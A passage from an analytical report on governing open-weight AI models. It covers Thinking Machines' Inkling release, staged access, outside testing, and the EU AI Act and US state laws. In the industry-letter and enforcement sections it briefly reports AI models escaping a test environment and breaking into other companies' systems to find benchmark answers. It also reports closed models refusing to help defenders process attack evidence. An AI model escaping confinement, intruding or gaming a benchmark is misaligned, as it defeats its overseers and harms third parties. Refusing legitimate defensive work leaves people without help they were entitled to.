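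| | Downloaded Inkling | Inkling on Tinker | Closed models on the research API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A use policy that may conflict with the licence | A contract | A contract that customers must extend to their own users |
| Withdrawing access | Impossible | Possible, except for weights already downloaded | Possible at any time, without notice |
| Usage logs | None | Technical data, and a right to review prompts, answers and customers' datasets | Technical data, and a right to review prompts and answers and train on them |
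| Customer relationship | None | A paying account holder | A contract, with the account held on another company's platform |

The limits on downloaded copies are in dispute. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads the weights and to every modified version. Its prohibitions include weapons work, malicious code, unlicensed medical or legal advice, and removing safeguards to produce prohibited material. Apache 2.0 contains no such restrictions. A user on the model's Hugging Face page objected that the company should either state clearly that extra terms apply or stop calling the licence Apache 2.0. *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, a third-party copy on the same site, offers the weights with no added restrictions. Nvidia also hosts the model, and its *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026) places use of the model under Nvidia's own model agreement.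 An auditor checking which uses the developer prohibits would find different terms for the same weights, depending on where they looked.

The limits on Tinker are much firmer. Under the *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines can suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules, and it may review what customers upload and generate, though it doesn't have to. But a customer can fine-tune Inkling on Tinker, download the result and run it somewhere else. Thinking Machines then receives no logs and can't shut the model off. Its best chance to observe a customer is during fine-tuning, when the training examples can reveal that someone is trying to remove a model's refusals.

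Outside auditors would see less data than the company does. The terms let Thinking Machines share technical usage data with third parties only in aggregated or de-identified form, and they protect customers' confidential datasets. To read actual prompts, an auditor would probably need a customer's permission or a legal order. Thinking Machines could require that permission in its contracts, and it could refuse service to customers whose medical or financial products had not passed an application audit. Strict requirements like these might drive customers to rival hosts or to their own machines, where they can use the same weights without meeting them. For now, the terms make customers responsible for their own datasets and disclaim the company's responsibility for fine-tuned models.

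### The stages of release

A developer can keep more control if it delays publishing the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published after releasing Inkling and a smaller model called Inkling-Small, proposes widening access in stages:

1. Selected defenders, such as organisations that maintain widely used software, query the model through an API. They look for weaknesses in their systems and fix them before attackers get the same help.
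2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build protective tools, such as filters that detect dangerous requests.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals to learn how its safeguards fail.
4. The public uses the model under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

The order is flexible, and Thinking Machines says a model need not reach the last stage. It concedes that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an API that only returns answers. The risk is still lower than with published weights, because the host can monitor users, keep its filters running and revoke access. The company also admits that defenders learn by working with capable models, but wider access gives more people the chance to misuse them.

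To decide when to widen access, the company would "choose the most open option the evidence supports". It asks which harmful tasks a model can complete, how easily people could use it for those tasks, and what happens once someone removes the safeguards. It also asks whether the outside world is ready, for example whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. These are sensible questions, but Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process or how to measure readiness. It promises a more detailed framework later, including stop conditions.

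So there is no fixed procedure for a stage that goes badly. While Thinking Machines still hosts the model, it can remove users, tighten its filters or extend the current stage. After the last stage it can do none of this for copies people have downloaded, and the company acknowledges that release is irreversible. The most important stop condition is therefore the one that applies before the weights are published, and an auditor would want to see it in writing before the tests begin. Otherwise a company under commercial pressure can decide after the tests that whatever it found was acceptable.

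The company asked whether publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own evaluations, commissioned outside testers, and tested versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the added risk was not likely to be material, because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas.

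This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it allows the accepted level of risk to rise with every release by any developer. Moonshot published the weights of the much stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July, twelve days after Inkling. A developer applying the same test in August could have justified releasing a considerably more capable model, even if society was no better prepared. Thinking Machines partly recognises this. It says that showing a model doesn't extend the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or its ease of customisation, would make harm easier.

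### Who checks from outside

Four organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect testing. This was a real model audit in several respects, since outsiders with relevant skills had early access and divided the main risks among themselves.

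The weakness of this process is that Thinking Machines commissioned the testers, summarised their findings and made the decision. The policy reports the testers' conclusions without scores and gives none of them the power to delay publication. The testers also judged risk relative to existing open-weight models, finding no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what those models allow and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards. Nobody examined the company itself, as a governance auditor would. Thinking Machines has since invited more outside work on its models, and in August it published its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) for researchers who want funding.

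The policy doesn't specify which version of Inkling-Small the outside testers used. Thinking Machines showed a preview on 15 July and said it was finishing the tests. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the company then continued training the previewed version for two weeks, mainly on coding tasks, before releasing the weights on 30 July. The published model scored higher on coding benchmarks than the preview. If the outside testers had only the preview, their results would not fully cover the model that people downloaded. The audited model can therefore differ from the released one even before anyone outside the company modifies it.

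Thinking Machines did not really follow the staged path with its first generation. It released Inkling's weights and public API on the same day, so it had no period of monitored public use to learn from. The second generation came closer. On 5 November, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a stronger model with closed weights, available only on Tinker. Customers could fine-tune it but could not download the results until the company published the weights. This is how staged release is meant to work, because Thinking Machines kept control of both the original and the fine-tuned versions for a time.

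However, the company planned to publish the weights the following week, once external testing was complete. A week is very little time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses, or for patterns of misuse to appear. Announcing the timetable before the tests had ended suggests the company expected to pass, although it described the release only as its intention. Thinking Machines does have an argument for speed, because models improve so quickly that lessons from a long delay may be out of date by the time anyone can use them. But this argument supports giving defenders earlier access at least as well as it supports shorter stages.

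### What the published documentation adds

The documents released with Inkling in July contain much less about safety decisions than the later policy. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers the design, hardware requirements, benchmark scores and, in a few paragraphs, safety. It mentions external testing without naming the testers, and it does not describe stages of access. It is more candid than the policy on one point, stating that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. It recommends that deployers add filters, usage limits and monitoring, and test the model for their own purposes. Thinking Machines would operate these measures itself during the early stages of access, but after the last stage they become advice to deployers it does not know.

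The release announcement emphasised refusals. On FORTRESS, a test of requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0%, the best result among the open-weight models in the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%, and the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%, though it also refused many harmless requests. The later policy states that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model, so Inkling's score describes the model as shipped and is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it.

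Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data might be a longer-lasting protection. Thinking Machines points to early research in which developers filtered out documents relevant to weapons, and the resulting models did worse on tests of harmful capabilities and about as well on everything else. The company also notes that a capable model might infer the missing knowledge. The model card says only that data processing "may include" filtering for safety or other objectives, so a reader can't tell whether the company filtered Inkling's data this way.

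The account of the training data is also thin. Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* makes very general statements, such as that the company began collecting data for model development in 2025 and uses synthetic data. In *Inkling*, a note on a widely read software blog, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the document and called the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI laboratories. DeepSeek, which foreign auditors could not reach, disclosed more about its training than Thinking Machines did. Yet a governance audit could fill most of these gaps, because Thinking Machines has staff to interview and records to inspect.

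### The industry letter of July 2026

Nine days after Inkling's release, a group of companies asked the American government not to restrict models like it. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts, argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, it argues that relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous, because they can suffer break-ins, misuse or failures that outsiders cannot detect, and each becomes a single point of failure when most of the economy depends on them. With open weights, it says, many more people can look for faults and build defences.

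An incident that same week gave the argument some support. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a benchmark. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack, because the leading American closed models could not distinguish the defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable model under their own control, but it leaves open the harder question of whether attackers benefit more.

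The argument also creates a problem for audit design. Having few developers makes deep audits affordable, but it also makes a failure at any one of them more serious. Good audits would reduce the danger, since an auditor inside a closed developer could detect some of the failures that the signatories say outsiders cannot see. Audits would help less with dependence, because a company that has built its work around one closed model would still be in trouble if the supplier withdrew it.

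The letter concedes the main difficulty with the alternative: developers lose control of the weights they publish, and altered copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". It still opposes "premature restrictions" and asks for rigorous testing and protections tied to demonstrated harms. Waiting for harm is reasonable for products that a company can recall, but it is a much weaker policy for weights, because hard-to-trace copies may be widely used by the time anyone demonstrates the harm. Testing would help only if it happened before publication, and the signatories do not propose to make it compulsory.

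Many of the signatories would gain commercially from what they ask for. The first version of the letter, on 24 July, had 25 names, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These companies sell chips or cloud computing, publish models, or fund startups that want cheaper ones. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day, though they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. By 28 July there were 77 signatories, and a version from August lists more than 250, including Amazon, which had not signed in July. The August list includes all five of the hosting companies that offered Inkling on its first day and Scale, one of the four outside testers, but not Thinking Machines. The signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong, but the letter is advocacy and offers little evidence for its safety claims.

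Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest on the other side, had not signed by August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He disputed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This is closer to what an auditor needs than a ban or a promise to act after harm.

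### The few-developer assumption after Inkling

Inkling gave some further reason to doubt the assumption about number. A company less than eighteen months old trained a capable model on its first major attempt, with help from methods and models that Chinese developers had published, although it also had $2 billion to spend. The assumption about reach held, because Thinking Machines is an identifiable American company that let four outside organisations test its model, and nothing about open release prevents a governance audit there. The assumption about control failed for the downloaded weights but held in part on Tinker, and it held for Inkling 2 Small while the weights stayed closed. The assumption about sameness failed by design, because the company's business is to help customers modify its model.

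The remaining oversight consisted of voluntary testing before release, a use policy of doubtful legal force, and whatever monitoring Thinking Machines chose to do on its own service. Inkling's size was an unintended safeguard, because most users could not run it themselves and had to go through a host that could monitor them. Smaller models will not have this safeguard. On 20 November, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) introduced a Thinking Machines model with about 26 billion parameters, small enough for people to run on their own computers.

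## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose and open-source models

Thinking Machines chose to have outsiders test Inkling before release and decided what to publish about the results. Developers have less choice in the European Union, where the 2024 EU AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models and adds stricter ones for the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

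The Act leaves several boundaries vague, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain where the Commission draws them. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so for now they largely determine which obligations each provider has to meet.

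### Who counts as a provider

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Every model in the earlier table of training compute used at least 30 times that amount. A program that only plays chess or transcribes speech falls outside the definition, however much compute was used to train it.

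The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and first makes it available in the EU under their own name. It doesn't matter whether they charge for it or where they are based. Posting weights on a public hub counts as making the model available, and the provider is the company that posts them, not the hub. If a consortium builds the model, its coordinator is usually the provider.

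A developer can fall outside this definition in two ways. The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who posts a model for free may not be covered. A developer can also state clearly that its model may not be used in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU, that company becomes the provider, even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

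### What providers owe

Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train its model. Most must also write technical documentation for the AI Office and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

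| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
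| Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The provider may learn this before training starts, because developers plan their computing in advance. The notice must state the compute to two significant figures. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. Good safeguards aren't grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class, because the guidelines treat them as a way of managing the risk.

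The duties start with the main pre-training run and last for the model's whole life. Anything the provider does to the model after that run begins counts as work on the same model, so Thinking Machines did not create a new model when it trained Inkling-Small for two more weeks after its preview. It did have to keep its documentation up to date. This is a sensible way to decide whether a changed model is still the same model when the original developer makes the changes.

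### The open-source exemption

The exemption in the third column of the table depends on the licence, what the provider publishes and whether the provider monetises the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information about use, including the model's capabilities and limitations. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify without being "open-source" in the usual sense.

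The European Commission doesn't treat a licence as open-source if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires users above a certain size to make a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify, because it requires large resellers to negotiate separately. An open-source licence may still prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

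A provider also loses the exemption if it monetises the model. The Commission counts a model as monetised if the provider offers it only on its own paid website, shows advertisements to people who use it there, or requires users to buy support to get access. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Optional paid services don't count as long as people can use the model freely without them.

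Inkling would have a good claim to the exemption if it were a smaller model. Its business model is compatible with the exemption because customers pay for Tinker, which nobody needs in order to use the weights. Its Apache 2.0 licence meets the licence conditions, and most of the company's separate use policy concerns serious harms, although the policy's ban on unlicensed medical and legal advice might be harder to defend.

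The duties that still apply under the exemption can produce very little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) follows the EU template, and the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The form requires a list of the most relevant websites, but the company only describes their subjects. The company must also say which models generated synthetic training data, and it answers "internal models and third party models", though it had named Kimi K2.5 in its announcement. The form has a single size band for any quantity of text above 10 trillion tokens, so an auditor could not work out Inkling's training compute from this document.

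### Inkling and the 10^25 threshold

Thinking Machines has not published a compute figure for Inkling, but the formula used earlier for DeepSeek-V3 gives an estimate for pre-training:

6 × 41 billion active parameters × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Inkling is therefore about 11% above the presumption. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would have kept pre-training just below.

The true total is probably a little higher, because the guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. After pre-training, Thinking Machines trained Inkling on more than 30 million practice attempts at tasks. If these averaged 20,000 tokens each (an invented figure), generating and learning from them would add about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2%. The compute used to generate examples with Kimi K2.5 also counts if the examples aren't public, even for those that Thinking Machines discarded.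 The compute that Moonshot used to train Kimi does not count, so a developer can train on a stronger model's output without adding most of that model's compute to its own total.

The guidelines also accept estimates accurate to within 30%. A company whose true figure was 1.1 × 10^25 could in good faith report 8.5 × 10^24 and conclude that it was under the systemic-risk threshold. Based on public evidence, Inkling is above it, but by less than the permitted error.

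Thinking Machines would also have a respectable case for contesting the classification. The presumption concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and under the guidelines this level isn't fixed. Inkling scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 53.3% for Claude Fable 5. The moving standard keeps the class small, but as with audits that cover only the leaders, a model can drop out of the class without becoming less dangerous.

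Inkling-Small is very probably below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With 12 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 139 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it, three times as many as Inkling. Yet the preview of Inkling-Small roughly matched Inkling on graduate-level science questions (88.3% against 87.2%) and on a standard coding test (77.4% against 77.6%), though it was much weaker on factual recall. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists the same Apache 2.0 licence. One company's two models may therefore have very different duties despite their similar ability, unless the Commission designates the smaller one.

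DeepSeek's R1 is an older example. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a May 2025 update that brought R1 back close to the best closed models. The online edition adds that the updated R1 beat Claude Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, at a time when Anthropic was warning that Opus 4 might help people build weapons of mass destruction. The benchmarks didn't measure that danger directly, but the presumption covers Opus 4 and does not cover R1.

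### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often build products by fine-tuning someone else's model. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

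For Inkling, a third of the estimated pre-training compute is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than DeepSeek used for all of V3's pre-training, and would cost about $6 million at V3's training speed and chip rental price. The table applies the same formula to changes of different sizes, using illustrative quantities of data.

| Change to Inkling | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third line |
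|---|---|---|
| Merging with another model, or compression | Little or none | About zero |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 2.5 × 10^18 | Less than a millionth |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| Further training on 1 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Further training on 15 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 100% |

Almost everything people do to open-weight models belongs in the first three rows. For its launch, Thinking Machines had Inkling write and run its own fine-tuning job, which trained it to avoid the letter "e" in its answers. The job took 96 training steps and about 27 minutes. Someone training away Inkling's refusals could also stay far below the threshold.

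The threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute is also too high to capture changes in capability. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 147,000 hours of chip time, roughly 5% of what V3 had taken. An outside company doing the same work would have produced a model far better at reasoning than V3 while staying far below the threshold.

The Commission argues that the test's relative threshold is fair because the same change takes more compute to make to a large model than to a small one. It admits that few current modifications may qualify and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". A modifier who qualifies has to document only the changes and the new training data, but if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

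The guidelines have no rule for adding up a series of small changes by different people. They do count the compute behind all the weights that go into a merged model, so combining two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would put the result above 10^25, even though the merge itself takes almost no training. It is unclear how this fits with a test based on the compute used for the modification. On Tinker, it may also be unclear who the modifier is, because under the guidelines, control of the weights can matter when a customer fine-tunes through an API.

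The one-third compute threshold is only an indication. The underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk, and the European Commission could argue that removing a dangerous model's safeguards causes such a change. So far, though, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it presents the compute threshold as the dividing line.

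### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets out what providers must achieve but gives little detail on how. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail for companies that choose to sign it. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. Signatories with such models send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model.

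The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't require outsiders to do this work. The Code goes further and provides for the free access for outside evaluators mentioned earlier. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may get inconsistent results, and plans to take this into account in enforcement.

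Özcan and colleagues report that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model once its weights are public. It calls for developers to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. This approach is realistic, but it makes pre-release tests more important.

The Code's signatories include several companies that publish weights, including Mistral, Google, IBM and OpenAI, but many of the most important open-weight developers are missing. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it considered the Code a restriction on innovation. The Commission's list from September 2026 still did not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu AI. Thinking Machines was not on the list either, and had said in its training summary that it was not a signatory.

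A company that doesn't sign the code of practice still has to obey the Act, but it gives up a convenient way to prove compliance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, non-signatories should report to the AI Office how they intend to comply. In principle, they can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Enforcement in late 2026

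The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be a large sum for a developer that gives its models away.

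Parliament and the member states amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act keeps the 3% fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, which is based on the consolidated text of 27 July. The Commission also adopted rules for its investigations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these took effect on 10 August and cover how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how companies can respond to its findings. A draft of the rules let the Commission demand access to source code, weights and the computers that host a model, according to the law firm CMS, and that access is deep enough for a real model audit.

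The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under the hypothetical workloads used earlier, 36 full-time auditors could cover twelve developers that each release four models a year. That is close to the thirteen developers with models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, but it would leave nobody to check modified copies.

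The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, as Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies had signed the Code, so we will learn little from this case about how the AI Office would handle a developer that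 refuses to cooperate.

Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. This extension covers many open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3 and original R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

### What the AI Office can order once weights are public

Legally, the AI Office can make the same demands of a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco as of one in Paris. Thinking Machines named a representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office someone to contact. But the open-source exemption removes the requirement to name a representative for smaller models, including those from countries where the Commission would have the most trouble enforcing a decision. Their providers must still cooperate under Article 53, according to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute. But if a company has no staff, customers or assets in Europe, the Commission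 has few ways to make it comply.

The AI Office can at least test the published weights without the company's help.

The Commission's power to recall a model is much weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones. It could presumably order Thinking Machines to remove Inkling from Hugging Face and stop serving it to Europeans on Tinker, but the order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. It might also not cover the independent mirror of Inkling's weights, since reposting an unchanged model probably doesn't make someone its provider. To reach those copies, the Commission would have to go to hubs and hosting companies.

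### Duties for those able to meet them

The best defence of the Act's design is that it places duties on the organisation that can carry them out. The original developer decides whether to release the model and has the training records, specialists and computing power. Someone who fine-tunes Inkling to summarise contracts has none of these. If every such person became a provider, the AI Office would receive thousands of reports with no useful information, and many people would stop modifying models or ignore the law. The Act has separate rules for companies that build and deploy AI systems, so a business that changes a model still has some responsibility for its product.

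The guidelines' justification for the one-third test also supports this design. It rests partly on the claim that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of many small modifications, such as removing refusals. A provider of a systemic-risk model should then have to consider those effects before release, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

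The main criticism is that a cheap modification can undo the safeguards evaluators examined without giving anyone new duties. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* cites research in which users accidentally weakened safeguards and standard tests failed to detect it. The think tank's earlier report warned of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. It proposed letting developers publish weights only to the extent that they had demonstrated the model's safety, with government AI safety institutes setting the thresholds.

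The criticism is persuasive for models below 10^25 FLOP, whose providers don't have to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. For models above that level, the design is defensible if the AI Office insists on tests of cheaply modified versions and is willing to object before release. Lowering the one-third compute threshold for modifications would achieve much less. A threshold low enough to cover someone who removes a model's refusals would also cover nearly every harmless fine-tune, and a person who intends to misuse a model is unlikely to file documentation.

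### The few-developer assumption in the AI Act

The assumption that only a few developers need auditing held for the Act's systemic-risk rules, mainly because they cover only models above a high compute threshold and a few others that the Commission may designate. Efficient models such as Inkling-Small probably fall outside these rules. The assumption that regulators can reach developers held in law, since the Act applies to foreign providers, but it was untested against an uncooperative developer abroad. The assumption that developers keep control of their models failed for published weights, which a recall order can't retrieve. The assumption that the audited model is the one in use held for changes by the original provider, but failed for almost all changes by others.

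The remaining oversight was strongest before release. A provider of a systemic-risk model had to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, whether or not it planned to publish the weights. After publication, the AI Office could test the original model and question or fine its developer. The Act required little more from providers of smaller open-source models than a copyright policy, a summary of the training content that could be as uninformative as Inkling's, and cooperation with the Commission on request.

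## American rules that reach only the largest developers

The first American state laws on advanced AI begin at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties, and most of their duties apply only to developers with high revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. No equivalent federal law exists, but in 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of new models before release, which reportedly exempts open-weight ones.

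### Two state laws with the same thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed and chip rental price, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million.

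New York later adopted the same tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. The changes replaced most of the original text with language close to California's. The original had also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The new text, published by the New York State Senate, drops that clause, so a company that cheaply copies much of a frontier model's ability has no duties under it.

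Both laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

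| | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a contact | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of assessments, normally every three months |
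| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No addition |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers (California) | No retaliation against safety staff | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Registration (New York) | None | A disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
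| Civil penalties | None for breaching the duties above | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million after the first |

Neither law requires an outside audit. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its release report must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently say so and still comply. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow.

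ARI, an advocacy group, argues that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is a fair criticism of both state laws, which let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Still, a large developer that publishes a framework must follow it. If it promises outside testing of every model and then skips the tests, the state can fine it.

### How the state laws treat published weights

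SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no open-source exemption. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for copying or modification, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must produce the same release report as one that sells access.

The state laws are also stricter in one respect than Thinking Machines' test for Inkling, which compared the model's risk with that of existing open-weight models. Under the laws, a developer can disregard dangerous information that is already public only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The developer can't dismiss a risk merely because a competitor's model could give the same answer.

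People who modify published weights have almost no duties under these laws. The laws define a frontier developer by the computing power the person has used or intends to use. Someone who downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and removes its refusals for a few hundred dollars therefore does not seem to qualify. The original developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies its own model, but not when someone else does.

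Incident reporting has a related problem, because a developer without logs from downloaded copies may first hear about an incident from the news. Hochul recognised this in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The memo would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party has modified the model. The amended statute doesn't include this language, but its 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred.

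### What happens when Z.ai meets the revenue test

A developer can release a highly capable model and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the threshold.

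Z.ai's models probably fall below the compute threshold too. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the earlier GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Z.ai could have used much more compute for GLM-5.2, but it would have needed about 15 times as much as for GLM-5 to reach the threshold of 10^26.

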